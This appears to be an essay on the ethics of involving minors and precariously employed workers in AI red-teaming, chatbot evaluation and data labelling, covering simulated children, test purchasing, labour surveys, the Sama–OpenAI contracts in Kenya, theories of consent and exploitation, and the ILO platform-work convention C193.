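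Many automated tests count a refusal as safe, but Cha and colleagues argue that a refusal may give a young person who was already reluctant to seek help one more reason not to ask again. The practitioners wanted chatbots to ask about the young person's situation, explain the risks and direct them to an adult they trust. A 15-year-old might be better than a therapist at judging whether such a reply sounds condescending, but the therapist has seen what happens to many teenagers after a bad response.

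The children's messages in these interviews were still artificial. The researchers had an AI system write 100 of them, based partly on documented cases of harm to children, and chose 12. Each conversation was only one message long, so the practitioners could not see a chatbot gradually encourage a lonely child to depend on it. Clinicians also disagree, and Cha and colleagues present clinicians' judgement as one perspective among several.

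### Simulated children

An AI model can also play the child in a whole conversation, so nobody has to write the prompts. But models are bad at imitating a child's limited knowledge. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough* (2026) told six models to act as Norwegian fifth-graders and compared their test results with those of real pupils. The pupils averaged 68.7%, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

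The paper also compared the models with the pupils using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and rises as they differ. Random guessing scored 0.518 and the models scored from 0.634 to 0.773, so random guessing resembled the pupils more than any of the models did. The most accurate model resembled them least, which suggests that more capable models won't automatically simulate children better.

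If a simulated child understands everything, testers can't use it to find out where a real child would misunderstand a warning or believe a confident lie. Results from school tests may not apply to conversations about self-harm, however, and researchers may find better methods than telling a model to act young.

It is also hard to tell when a simulation is good enough. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on testing how chatbots handle mental health, points out that there is no clear standard for judging how realistic simulated users are. Therapy transcripts are a poor standard because people are usually much more direct with chatbots than with therapists. Simulations may also reproduce stereotypes, for example by making every depressed teenager sound the same.

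Simulated conversations can look convincing individually even if the whole set does not, so *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations on eight features, including emotion, message length and errors. The simulations missed some of the ways real users behave in particular fields. The study was not about children, but developers could make the same comparison with teenagers' conversations if they held them lawfully and protected the teenagers' privacy. This would improve the tests without asking any minor to write a new message about suicide.

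### Test purchases and age checks

British authorities already use minors to test shops. In a test purchase, a young volunteer tries to buy something they are too young to buy, usually while an officer watches nearby. The London borough of Croydon recruits 14- to 16-year-olds to try to buy knives, alcohol, fireworks and cigarettes, according to Croydon Trading Standards' leaflet *We Want You*.

Under the Better Regulation Delivery Office's *Age Restricted Products and Services* (2014), a code of practice for England and Wales, the volunteer's welfare always comes first. Officers must explain the operation to the volunteer, and to a parent if the volunteer is under 18, and get their agreement. They should stop if the volunteer shows distress or reluctance. No payment may depend on whether the shop makes the sale.

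The Scottish Government's *A Practical Guide to Test Purchasing in Scotland* says that at least two officers should normally accompany the volunteer, with one responsible for the volunteer's safety. Volunteers learn beforehand what to say, and must leave if the seller refuses, without trying to change the seller's mind. They may receive expenses, vouchers or cash, but Scottish law does not treat them as employed.

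These operations show that using minors as testers can be acceptable, but they are safer than red-teaming. A volunteer who buys vodka hands it to an officer and never drinks it, whereas a chatbot tester usually has to read the harmful answer to know that the test has worked. A red-teamer's most useful work also often begins after a refusal, when the Scottish volunteer would have to leave.

There is also less need for a minor in a chatbot test. A shopkeeper sees the customer's face, so a 40-year-old can't test whether the shop sells to 15-year-olds. But an adult can pose as a minor to a chatbot that relies on a stated birth date. Online shops are similar, and Croydon Council (2024) sometimes has volunteers give them a false age, with a parent's consent, to check whether the shops look for better evidence than a customer's word.

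Age-checking software is different because some of it estimates age from a face, and developers can't find out whether it mistakes 15-year-olds for adults without testing it on 15-year-olds. The Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the Australian government commissioned, assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, partly through trials in schools. A pupil who looks into a camera doesn't have to see anything upsetting, so the main risk is to privacy.

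The Australian Government's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B* lists informed participation and keeping as little personal data as possible among the trial's ethical principles. However, the Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, argues that the trial did not comply with national standards for research ethics and that its report should be retracted. Even a test with harmless content needs ethical review that outsiders can examine.

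### On what terms could minors take part?

Parents should consent and the minor should separately assent, as in Solyst's workshop, where participants could also skip any activity or leave. The minor should be asked to assent again as the work continues. The Scottish Government's example forms for test purchasing (2007) include one for each night's operation, which makes it easy for a volunteer who disliked the previous operation to decline the next.

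The main objection to requiring parental consent is that it excludes some of the minors most at risk from chatbots. Cha and colleagues cite research showing that these minors are the least likely to appear in studies that require it. For instance, a gay teenager who hasn't come out can't easily ask a parent to approve a test about coming out. But that teenager also has less support at home if the test goes badly. Developers could turn to practitioners, or to 18- and 19-year-olds, who can consent for themselves and remember being 16. Their slang may be slightly out of date, but it is closer to a minor's than an older contractor's would be.

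Minors should also work only on safe topics, such as stereotypes, homework help, false information about subjects they know well, and whether a chatbot talks down to them. This rule keeps them from testing for the failures that matter most, but teenagers can still help to design better tests. They could suggest questions that adults overlook and, once an adult has checked that a warning is suitable, say whether it makes sense to them. There is plenty of this work to do, because Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had evaluated few of the proposed protections, often for technical performance rather than for whether they prevented harm.

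A simple experiment could show how much teenagers' wording affects chatbots' answers. Adults would write prompts about exam stress or an argument with a friend, teenagers would rewrite them in their own words, and adults would send both versions to the same chatbots. If the answers hardly differed, adult testers could probably manage without teenage writers. If they differed more, developers would have a good reason to pay teenagers for help with wording, while adults continued to run the dangerous tests.

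Safe prompts can produce unsafe answers, as the search-bar suggestion showed, so minors also need supervision. A teacher with 25 pupils and 25 laptops can't watch each screen as closely as two officers can watch one volunteer in a shop. Small groups would help, as would having an adult run the prompts and share only suitable answers. But young people may hold back when supervised. Cha and colleagues note that children often withhold sensitive information when adults can't promise confidentiality, and a supervisor who sees signs of abuse can't promise to keep them secret. This should matter less for mild topics. Solyst and colleagues limited the intrusion by taking notes and recording screens without sound.

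Nobody should pay minors a bonus for each harmful answer they get from an AI system, because it would encourage them to keep going after the work had become upsetting. In a workshop for minors, the participants' welfare should come before the number of faults found, even if bonuses would motivate testers to find more. Solyst and colleagues leave open whether young people should be compensated, but paying nothing could be exploitative if a company profits from the results. A flat hourly rate is fairest. Solyst and colleagues' rate of $10 looks low next to the $75 gift card that Cha and colleagues gave each practitioner for an interview of about an hour.

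Under the English and Welsh code, officers should also turn down volunteers who seem too keen to catch a business out. In AI testing, the same rule would exclude some of the most persistent testers, which would be a real loss because persistence helps in this work. But a teenager who badly wants to make the chatbot fail may be slow to admit that its answers have become upsetting.

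## Is it fair to give this work to people with few other options?

People who need this week's pay may have to keep reading disturbing material when someone with savings could refuse the task or quit, so insecure work can make the same material more dangerous. If companies refused to give distressing work to people with few alternatives, those people would lose income they need without being offered anything better. There is a stronger case for banning the insecure contracts that make it so hard to refuse.

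### What it costs to refuse a task

A precarious worker lacks secure hours, income or legal employment protection. Suppose two people open the same description of a child being tortured, and both want to skip it. One has a monthly salary and loses nothing by skipping. The other is paid a fixed amount per passage, so if she skips it she earns nothing for the several minutes she has already spent reading.

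Quotas put pressure even on salaried workers, because each skipped passage leaves less time to reach the day's target. Unpaid waiting adds to the pressure, because after two hours without a task, few people who need money will turn down the first one that appears.

Platform workers can also lose access to the work. If software suspends accounts without explanation, a worker can't tell whether skipping tasks will count against her, even if the rules allow her to skip them. In March 2024 the platform Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces.

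Non-disclosure agreements make it risky for workers to ask anyone outside the company whether a task is normal or what to do about it. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, found that these agreements routinely prevent workers from reporting harm or seeking redress.

Lack of health insurance mainly makes it riskier to accept a disturbing task, because a worker who develops nightmares may be unable to pay for a therapist. But insurance that comes with the job can also trap people in the job, because they would lose it if they quit while ill.

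### What American data workers report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, provides some of the most detailed evidence on these pressures. AWU-CWA is a union for Google's workers and contractors, part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity is a non-profit. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors on tasks ranging from rating search results to red-teaming.

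The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which would come to $22,620 a year. But 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them for time without tasks. Someone with the median wage and hours who waited another eight hours unpaid would earn $11.76 an hour, counting the waiting time. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly for food and medical care.

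About 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost three months of work after what seemed to be an automated flag, and was reinstated only because a manager intervened. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most respondents said they could opt out or move to another project, so workers in insecure jobs can sometimes refuse. However, 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. Others had the right to opt out but could not afford to use it. A worker at the outsourcing firm Telus, who had seen videos of people dying and cats being tortured, said that after opting out "I might not be working at all". Another contractor had to ask a team leader for permission to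 leave a task.

Red-teamers can face a harsher version of pay per task. One worker described projects that gave testers two hours to make an AI system misbehave and paid them nothing if they failed. This gives testers a strong reason to try more disturbing approaches as the deadline approaches. It also makes little sense for the developer, because it is useful to know that a model resisted two hours of attacks.

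We can't tell from the survey how common these conditions are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances had more reason to answer. AWU-CWA is also a union, and unions campaign for better conditions. Some of the figures are inconsistent, too. Independent contractors make up 19% of respondents in one place and 23% in another. The interviews are more useful because they show how a worker can sign a consent form and still be unable to refuse.

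Changing workers' legal status would not solve all of this. Full-time employees and independent contractors both earned a median of about $21 an hour, while part-time employees, the largest group, earned a median of $14.60.

### Who sets the terms?

An outsourcing firm can't easily let people skip tasks if its client set the deadline assuming that nobody would. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, Silva identified at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them.

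Silva relied on press reports, union statements and company publications, and did not analyse the text of contracts, despite the title. One of the reports described a platform used by Google that made workers give up their right to collective legal action. The research project Fairwork had assessed working conditions at four of the 30 companies, and each scored below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage.

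The suppliers dispute this account. Appen told SOMO that it now pays at least the local minimum wage and offers wellness services for sensitive projects. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation too subjective and said its contributors choose when and how much they work.

Silva mainly argues that technology companies have power over the working conditions of people they don't employ directly. A single client can provide 14% to 48% of a supplier's revenue. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, a year after American raters on the project won a large pay rise. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing doesn't prove that the pay rise was the reason. But a supplier that depends this much on one client has reason to worry about raising wages.

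Workers have similar reason to fear speaking out. In February 2026, annotators at the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi told Swedish journalists that they had watched intimate footage recorded by Meta's smart glasses, including people undressing and having sex. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that most of them worked on the Meta project. Whatever Meta's reasons were, workers thinking of reporting a disturbing task now have to consider that a thousand colleagues might lose their jobs too.

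### OpenAI's labellers in Kenya

OpenAI had also paid Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo found three contracts from late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one for each subject.

Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. At 250 passages, a worker would have about two minutes for each, and some passages were over a thousand words. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. They could see counsellors, but said sessions were rare because of pressure to work faster. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time.

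Junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. After tax they took home at least $1.32 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said take-home pay was higher, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered team leaders, benefits and infrastructure.

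OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that Sama limited their exposure. Even if workers could opt out, doing so may have been expensive, because the bonus added about 41% to the basic salary and workers who later moved to other projects lost it.

In February 2022 Sama cancelled the work, eight months early. Sama said it did so after OpenAI asked it to collect images in illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. Managers told workers they didn't want to expose them to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one worker recalled. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects, and the others lost their jobs.

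The same people said that the work had harmed them and that they wanted to keep it. Quoting only one of these statements makes the ethics look easier than they are. Sama was liquidating by November 2026, according to a letter to creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

### What the Data Labelers Association wants

Kenyan data workers have organised to improve these jobs. In August 2024 some attended a workshop in Nairobi with content moderators from the German city of Essen, who had won regular breaks from their screens. The workshop inspired the Kenyans to set up the Data Labelers Association, as its president recounts (Kinyua, in *Organizing Across Borders*). The association launched in February 2025 and gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*.

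The Association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to label pornography for eight hours a day, then work a second job in which he posed as various characters and exchanged sexual messages with strangers. He developed insomnia and PTSD and eventually stopped. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reported in 2026 that the Association was campaigning for better pay, mental health services and benefits, and for an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

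In an interview about AI and work (Kinyua 2026, *Human Capital*), Joan Kinyua, the president, said she wants normal hours, holidays, affordable medical care and an end to arbitrary account closures. She also wants to know which company she is working for and what it is building. She points out that many of the workers have university degrees and good English, but Kenya has too few jobs for them. Workers can therefore have few other options and still be able to understand a contract.

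SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* lists demands that the Association's members drew up with German workers and African content moderators. They want developers to hire data workers directly as employees, on long-term contracts. They also want job descriptions to state what material people will see, and contracts to omit the phrase "any other duties".

They also want compulsory assessments of each person's tolerance for extreme content, before and throughout the job. These would exclude some people because the material is likely to hurt them, not because they are poor.

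The Association doesn't speak for every Kenyan data worker. People who have left the work may prefer to see less of it, and people who like choosing their hours may not want a long-term contract. But its position makes it hard to argue that a ban on hiring precarious workers would be for their sake. The Association is drafting a code of conduct for employers, and the outsourcing firm CloudFactory says it is willing to offer longer contracts and better pay, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. The Association has become a model for others, including the international network Data Workers United, which held its first meeting in late November 2026 (Dachwitz 2026, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*).

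### Is the work harmful enough to justify exclusion?

The case against companies hiring precarious workers for this work is that it is harmful and that people with few other options can't freely consent to it.

Only some AI evaluation and oversight tasks are harmful. Moderators who see distressing material every day report more distress, and some become seriously ill, but there is much less evidence on red-teaming. Rating a chatbot's tone rarely hurts anyone. A ban on hiring precarious workers for any of this work would therefore take harmless jobs away from many people.

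Distressing tasks probably do more harm to workers in insecure jobs, who may be unable to take a break or pay for treatment. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya who reported 60 incidents of psychological harm. But the survey had no comparison group of workers in secure jobs, and nobody has measured how much less harm the same people would suffer doing the same tasks on better contracts.

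We usually let adults take dangerous jobs. Deep-sea fishing kills people, and many of those who do it need the money. We expect the owner to provide a seaworthy boat, but we do not turn fishermen away because they are poor. Excluding precarious workers from AI evaluation and oversight work would be justified only if something were wrong with their consent.

### Can people with few options consent?

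The best support for this worry comes from Serena Olsaretti's *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), which argues that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. On this account, a mother who labels descriptions of rape because her children would otherwise go hungry does not choose voluntarily, even if nobody threatens her.

But a choice can be involuntary in this sense and still give someone else permission to act. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative, yet the surgeon may operate if the patient understands the risks and agrees. It would be cruel to refuse because the patient was desperate. Likewise, if a lack of alternatives made consent worthless, it would be wrong to hire anyone who badly needed work.

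Deception is a better reason than poverty to doubt a worker's consent. Recruiters for content moderation often target desperate people in Nairobi's slums and present the work as a prestigious technology job, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*. A worker who thinks she is taking a customer service job has not consented to watching videos of murders. That would be true even if she were rich, but poverty makes it harder for her to quit once she finds out.

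Threats also undermine consent, and they are more common once someone has the job. A threat, unlike an offer, leaves people worse off if they refuse. An unemployed woman who is asked to take a job labelling violent text has received an offer, because she loses nothing by refusing. Telling a woman who has rated search results for two years that she must now label violent text or leave is much closer to a threat, because she has come to rely on the income. Some of the American consent forms seem to have worked this way.

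Companies can remedy both problems without turning anyone away. They can describe the material before people apply, and let workers refuse it without losing the job they already have. Any remaining doubt about consent must come from poverty alone, and the example of the patient shows that poverty alone doesn't make consent invalid.

### Can a job be exploitative if both sides gain?

A deal can be unfair even when both sides freely consent to it. Alan Wertheimer argues in *Exploitation* (1996) that one person exploits another by taking unfair advantage of them, and that this can happen even when both gain and both agree. In the English case of *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), for example, the master of a tug refused to provide a rope to a ship in danger for less than £1,000. The ship's master agreed, and was far better off than if he had refused. The court reduced the payment to £200.

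For Wertheimer, a fair price is roughly what informed people would agree on in a competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other's situation. The tug had no competitors, so it could charge far more. The standard is harder to apply to the labellers at Sama. If many Nairobi employers were competing for staff and still paid $1.32 an hour, the wage might count as fair, however low it was. Some philosophers think this shows the standard is too weak. Ruth Sample, in *Exploitation* (2003), argues that we also exploit people when we profit from dealing with them while neglecting what they need to live well. On her view, a company that knows its labellers need therapy and doesn't provide it may exploit them even if it pays the market wage.

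Wertheimer also argues that a deal can be wrong without being something the law should forbid. The English court changed the price of the rescue rather than banning paid rescues, which would have left ships to sink. That precedent supports raising labellers' pay rather than excluding them from the work.

Matt Zwolinski questions whether such deals are wrong. In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007), he argues that when workers choose a sweatshop job over their alternatives, outsiders have a strong reason not to take that option away. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008), he relies on the nonworseness claim, which holds that if you have every right not to deal with someone, a deal that benefits them and that they agree to can't be morally worse than no deal. If OpenAI had hired nobody in Kenya, few people would have complained, so it seems odd to blame the company more for hiring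 people who wanted the job than for ignoring them.

The nonworseness claim applies only if the workers benefit. A labeller who earned $240 a month and then spent years with PTSD may be worse off than if OpenAI had never sent the work to Kenya. Most labellers may gain while a few lose badly, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will lose.

The claim itself also has a problem, because an act can be wrong even if it helps someone and you were free not to help at all. Joe Horton gives an example in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to crush two children, and you can rescue them only by letting it crush your arms. You may do nothing, because nobody could demand that sacrifice. But if you do make it, and could save both children without further harm to yourself, it would be wrong to save only one.

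In the same way, a company may be free not to hire people in Nairobi, but if it does hire them, it may owe them more than the least they would accept. The analogy works best for protections that cost almost nothing, such as an honest job description. Unlike saving the second child, counselling and shorter shifts cost money, and a company might hire fewer people if it had to provide them. We can't work out from Horton's example how much a developer must spend, but the example does refute the idea that any deal better than nothing can't be criticised.

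### Does extra pay for distressing tasks distort people's judgement?

Medical ethicists have debated a similar question for decades, because some trials pay people to take risks. The Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of principles for research on people, warns against undue influence through an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward". Ethicists worry that a large payment could make people ignore a danger or hide a medical condition that should exclude them.

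Ezekiel Emanuel replies in *Ending Concerns About Undue Inducement* (2004) that an attractive payment is a problem only if it leads someone to take a serious risk against their better judgement. An ethics committee should already have rejected any trial with unreasonable risks, so if it has done its job, nobody can make a terrible mistake by joining for the money.

Experiments mostly support him. For *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, Halpern and colleagues (2021) offered people different sums to join two real trials. Enrolment in one rose from about 22% without payment to 47% with $500, while payment made no clear difference in the other. They found no evidence in either trial that money made people less sensitive to risk or worked mainly on the poor. *Informative Inducement* (Cryder and colleagues, 2010) found that people took a higher payment as a sign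 of greater danger and spent longer reading about the risks.

There is little reason to think that Sama's $70 bonus stopped workers from understanding what they would read. If anything, the bonus was a warning that the material would be disturbing. Without it, they would have read the same material for less money.

The labellers' position is more worrying than that of trial participants for two reasons. First, usually no ethics committee or similar body has checked that the risk is reasonable, so Emanuel's reassurance does not apply. Second, someone who joins a trial makes one main decision, while a labeller has to decide every day whether to continue, by which time her rent may depend on the bonus. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who took part in the American survey, proposed moving people from sensitive content to another role with equivalent pay after six months to a year at most. They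 would then not lose the extra money when they stopped.

### Would exclusion help the people it excludes?

Precarious workers value the income because they have few other ways to earn it. A Syrian refugee in Lebanon called her study for the Data Workers' Inquiry *"If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks"*. The title is a complaint about the work, but also a reason not to take it away, since these workers have no other job to go to.

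People paid by the task also vary in how much they depend on the work, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as desperate. About 60% of crowd workers in a survey described by UCLA Anderson Review used such work to supplement another job, while 45% of the American data workers had no other job.

Flexibility matters most to people whom ordinary jobs exclude. In the American survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability. One contractor had caught COVID three times in an on-campus job and moved to online work because the lasting symptoms got worse each time. Another respondent worked while her small daughter played and napped, because she couldn't afford childcare. Employers could guarantee pay and still let people choose their hours, but many don't.

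When Sama's project for OpenAI ended, the labellers lost either their bonus or their job, which suggests that a ban could leave workers worse off. But nobody measured whether the labellers' mental health improved afterwards, and avoiding an illness could be worth more than the lost pay. Those who decided to end the project had not asked the labellers what they wanted.

Excluding people from this work because they have few other options is paternalistic, since it overrides adults' choices for their own good. It is also insulting, because it implies that poverty makes people unable to judge their own interests. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguishes this from "soft" paternalism, which interferes only when a choice isn't really the person's own, for instance because someone has misled her. Soft paternalism could justify stopping a recruiter from advertising moderation as customer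 service, but not turning away a Kenyan graduate who knows exactly what the job involves.

A ban on insecure contracts may also look paternalistic, because it limits what workers can agree to. John Stuart Mill replied to this objection in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Suppose all workers would prefer a nine-hour day to a ten-hour one. Each still has a reason to work ten hours if the others work nine, so all may end up working ten. A legal limit would then give workers what they want but can't get alone.

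A labeller who insists on skipping the most disturbing passages may likewise lose her place to someone who doesn't. If every contract had to protect workers who skip such passages, nobody could win work by giving up that protection. The joint demands from Kenya and Germany are evidence that many workers want such a rule, though those who prefer to work by the task would lose something.

### Three policies

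Suppose a woman in Nairobi who cleans offices whenever there is work applies to label violent text. If companies had to turn away precarious workers, the firm would reject her because of her circumstances. If the law banned precarious contracts for distressing tasks, the firm could hire her, but only with guaranteed hours and a wage that didn't fall when she skipped a passage. If companies could hire precarious workers on precarious contracts with strong protections, she could still be paid by the task, with counselling, limits on exposure and payment for tasks she declined.

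| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Poverty makes consent invalid | Barring precarious workers |
| Workers can't afford to refuse tasks | Barring precarious contracts |
| A deal can benefit workers and still be unfair | Better pay and protections, on either kind of contract |
| Workers need the income | Hiring precarious workers |
| Some workers need flexibility | Allowing both with strong protections |
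| Exclusion is paternalistic | Hiring precarious workers on honest terms |

The only claim that supports barring precarious workers is that poverty makes consent invalid, and that claim fails. The policy would also be ugly in practice, because a firm would have to ask applicants about their savings, debts and other jobs, and the applicants who most needed the work would have the most reason to lie.

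Allowing both with strong protections does most to respect individual choice, but protections only help workers who are able to use them. Sama's labellers were entitled to counselling, and OpenAI believed they could opt out of the work, yet workers said they rarely saw a counsellor. Workers who can lose their accounts without explanation will also find it hard to complain when a company breaks its own rules.

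Barring precarious contracts is therefore the better policy for work that regularly exposes people to distressing material. The contract should guarantee enough hours to live on, protect pay when someone refuses a task, and require reasonable notice before the work ends. The low pay of part-time employees in the American survey suggests that calling people employees would not be enough. Task-by-task work could remain legal for rating harmless material, and for short, supervised sessions with full pay even if people stop early.

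Secure contracts cost more, so some people who need this work might not get it. But wages were a small part of what OpenAI paid. Doubling the take-home pay of a labeller on $1.32 an hour would have added about 11% to the $12.50 Sama charged, before any extra tax. OpenAI might have hired somewhat fewer labellers at that price, but it probably would not have abandoned a filter it needed to make ChatGPT fit for public use.

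## What protection does platform labour law give reviewers?

Labour law mostly protects employees, and platforms usually treat reviewers as self-employed. The ILO's new convention on platform work, C193, would protect both groups, but it is not yet in force and does not mention mental health. The EU's Platform Work Directive makes it easier for reviewers to prove that they are employees, but it covers only work done in the EU, and only four member states wrote it into national law on time.

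### Why employment status matters

Suppose two women rate the same chatbot's answers about suicide, and both develop insomnia and panic attacks. One is an employee, so depending on the country she may have sick pay, a minimum wage, notice before dismissal and insurance for work-related illness. The other is self-employed. She stops earning the day she stops working, and to get compensation she usually has to sue and prove that someone was at fault.

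Lawmakers treated employees and self-employed people differently because they thought of the self-employed as small businesses. A self-employed plumber sets her own prices, chooses her customers and can refuse a dangerous job. Few reviewers can do the same. The platform usually fixes the rate for each task, provides detailed instructions and can close a reviewer's account.

Companies save money by calling workers self-employed, because they avoid paid leave, social insurance contributions and often the minimum wage. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that one in five platform workers in the EU is misclassified. If that is right, most platform workers really are self-employed, and stricter enforcement of employment status would not help them.

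### How courts test for misclassification

Courts in most countries decide whether someone is an employee by looking at what happens in practice, especially who controls the work, rather than relying on the contract's wording alone. A reviewer could argue that she is an employee because the platform sets her pay, tells her how to judge each answer, scores her accuracy and sends her fewer tasks when her score falls. The platform could reply that she logs in when she likes, declines tasks and also works for two of its competitors.

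De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that control through software should also count when a court decides whether a platform is an employer. This includes automated ratings, task allocation and the power to deactivate accounts. A platform may have no human supervisors, and if only human supervision counted, a company could avoid being classed as an employer by replacing its managers with software.

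Identity checks can also be evidence that reviewers are employees. An Irish lawyer quoted by Parekh and Bell in *EU Platform Work Directive* points out that someone who does not provide a service personally can't be an employee. A self-employed translator, for example, can often pass a job to a colleague. A platform that scans its reviewers' faces to stop them from sharing accounts is requiring each of them to do the work personally.

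A platform's best argument that reviewers are self-employed is usually that they choose their own hours. They have less of this freedom if tasks appear without warning and disappear within an hour, because a reviewer who needs the money has to keep checking. But someone who rates answers on a few evenings a month, between other clients, may really be self-employed. She can still come across a description of torture, so she needs some protection that doesn't depend on her employment status.

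### Whom C193 covers

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) provides some protection of this kind. The International Labour Conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Governments, employers and workers all vote at the conference.

Article 1 defines a digital platform worker as anyone who works for pay through a digital labour platform, "regardless of their classification of status in employment". The definition includes online work, so it covers people who label data, rate chatbots or red-team them through a platform. It does not cover volunteers, because they are unpaid.

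Under C193, a company is a platform only if it uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work. An outsourcing firm whose managers hand out tasks in an office may not qualify, so some reviewers with the most distressing jobs could fall outside C193, though ordinary labour law should still protect them as employees.

Under Article 2, the convention applies to all platforms and their workers, but a government may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if covering them raises special problems of a substantial nature. It must first consult employers' and workers' organisations, then explain the exclusion to the ILO and, where practicable, extend coverage later. Online work would be hard to defend as a limited category because Article 1 expressly includes it, though a country competing for data-labelling contracts might be tempted to exclude it.

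Article 3 requires governments to promote workers' fundamental rights on platforms, including the abolition of child labour and a safe and healthy working environment. It sets no new minimum age, so the older child labour conventions still determine what minors may do. The article matters more for adults because it also applies to the self-employed. De Stefano notes that international safety rules have sometimes been tied more closely to employment.

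### Illness and the right to stop

Under Article 4, governments must take measures to prevent occupational accidents, occupational diseases and any other injuries to platform workers' health. They may adapt these measures to workers' employment status, but De Stefano argues that they can't use status to exclude anyone. For a reviewer, prevention might mean the platform has to warn her about the material and limit how much of it she sees in a day.

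The article does not specify whether trauma from reading counts as an occupational disease. But the ILO's own list of occupational diseases has included post-traumatic stress disorder since 2010, so a government would have trouble arguing that such diseases must be physical.

Article 4 also requires governments to specify the responsibilities of public authorities, platforms, workers and "other relevant actors". A government could use that last phrase to give duties to the AI developer, which chose the material and often knows best how disturbing it is. But the convention does not require this, and a government thinking mainly of taxi apps may see no reason to regulate the platform's customers.

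Article 5 gives workers the right to leave a situation if they reasonably believe it presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health". They must tell the platform without delay, and they are protected from "undue consequences". De Stefano reads this as covering online workers exposed to harmful content or abusive interactions, as well as riders in severe weather and exhausted drivers. He also thinks it forbids hidden penalties, such as an algorithm sending a reviewer fewer tasks after she stops work.

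De Stefano discloses that he advised the workers' side during the negotiations and drafted a proposal for the International Trade Union Confederation. His reading favours workers, but it fits the text, which does not limit "health" to physical health.

"Imminent" is harder to apply. A reviewer who starts having flashbacks while reading about a rape has a good case for stopping at once. Someone who feels fine today but expects another month of such passages to make her ill has a weaker case, even though stopping early might do her more good. Article 5 is therefore more useful for stopping in an emergency than for limiting exposure, and Article 4 is the better basis for daily limits.

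It is also unclear whether losing the fee for an unfinished task counts as an undue consequence. If it doesn't, a reviewer paid by the task will still lose money whenever she uses the right.

### Classification, suspensions and contracts

Article 9 requires governments to ensure that workers are correctly classified, "guided mainly by the facts" about how they work and are paid. De Stefano says this is the first ILO convention to adopt the principle that contractual labels can't override the facts, although a non-binding ILO recommendation did so in 2006.

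EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation that follows work-safety policy, points out that Article 9 does not presume that platform workers are employees. A reviewer may therefore still have to prove her employment status in court. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* criticises the article for leaving significant room for national interpretation. De Stefano replies that this room also lets governments adopt their own presumption of employment. It does, but the governments most reluctant to adopt one are unlikely to use it that way.

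A worker's status still matters under C193. Article 10 requires governments to guarantee employees any applicable minimum wage, but only to "give consideration" to doing so for other platform workers. A self-employed reviewer could therefore have the right to leave a dangerous task but still earn less than the minimum wage.

Under Article 15, a reviewer can ask for a written explanation if software restricts her access to work. If it withholds money due to her, suspends her account or ends her engagement, she can also ask for a review, and governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano argues that a person must be able to reverse the decision, since the same software would probably repeat its mistake.

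Article 15 doesn't apply when a human makes the decision. If staff at a company like Mercor remove a contractor because a colleague suspected her of using a chatbot, she has no right to an explanation under it. Article 17 may help, because it requires governments to prohibit suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. It should also protect a reviewer if a platform suspends her for using her right to leave dangerous work.

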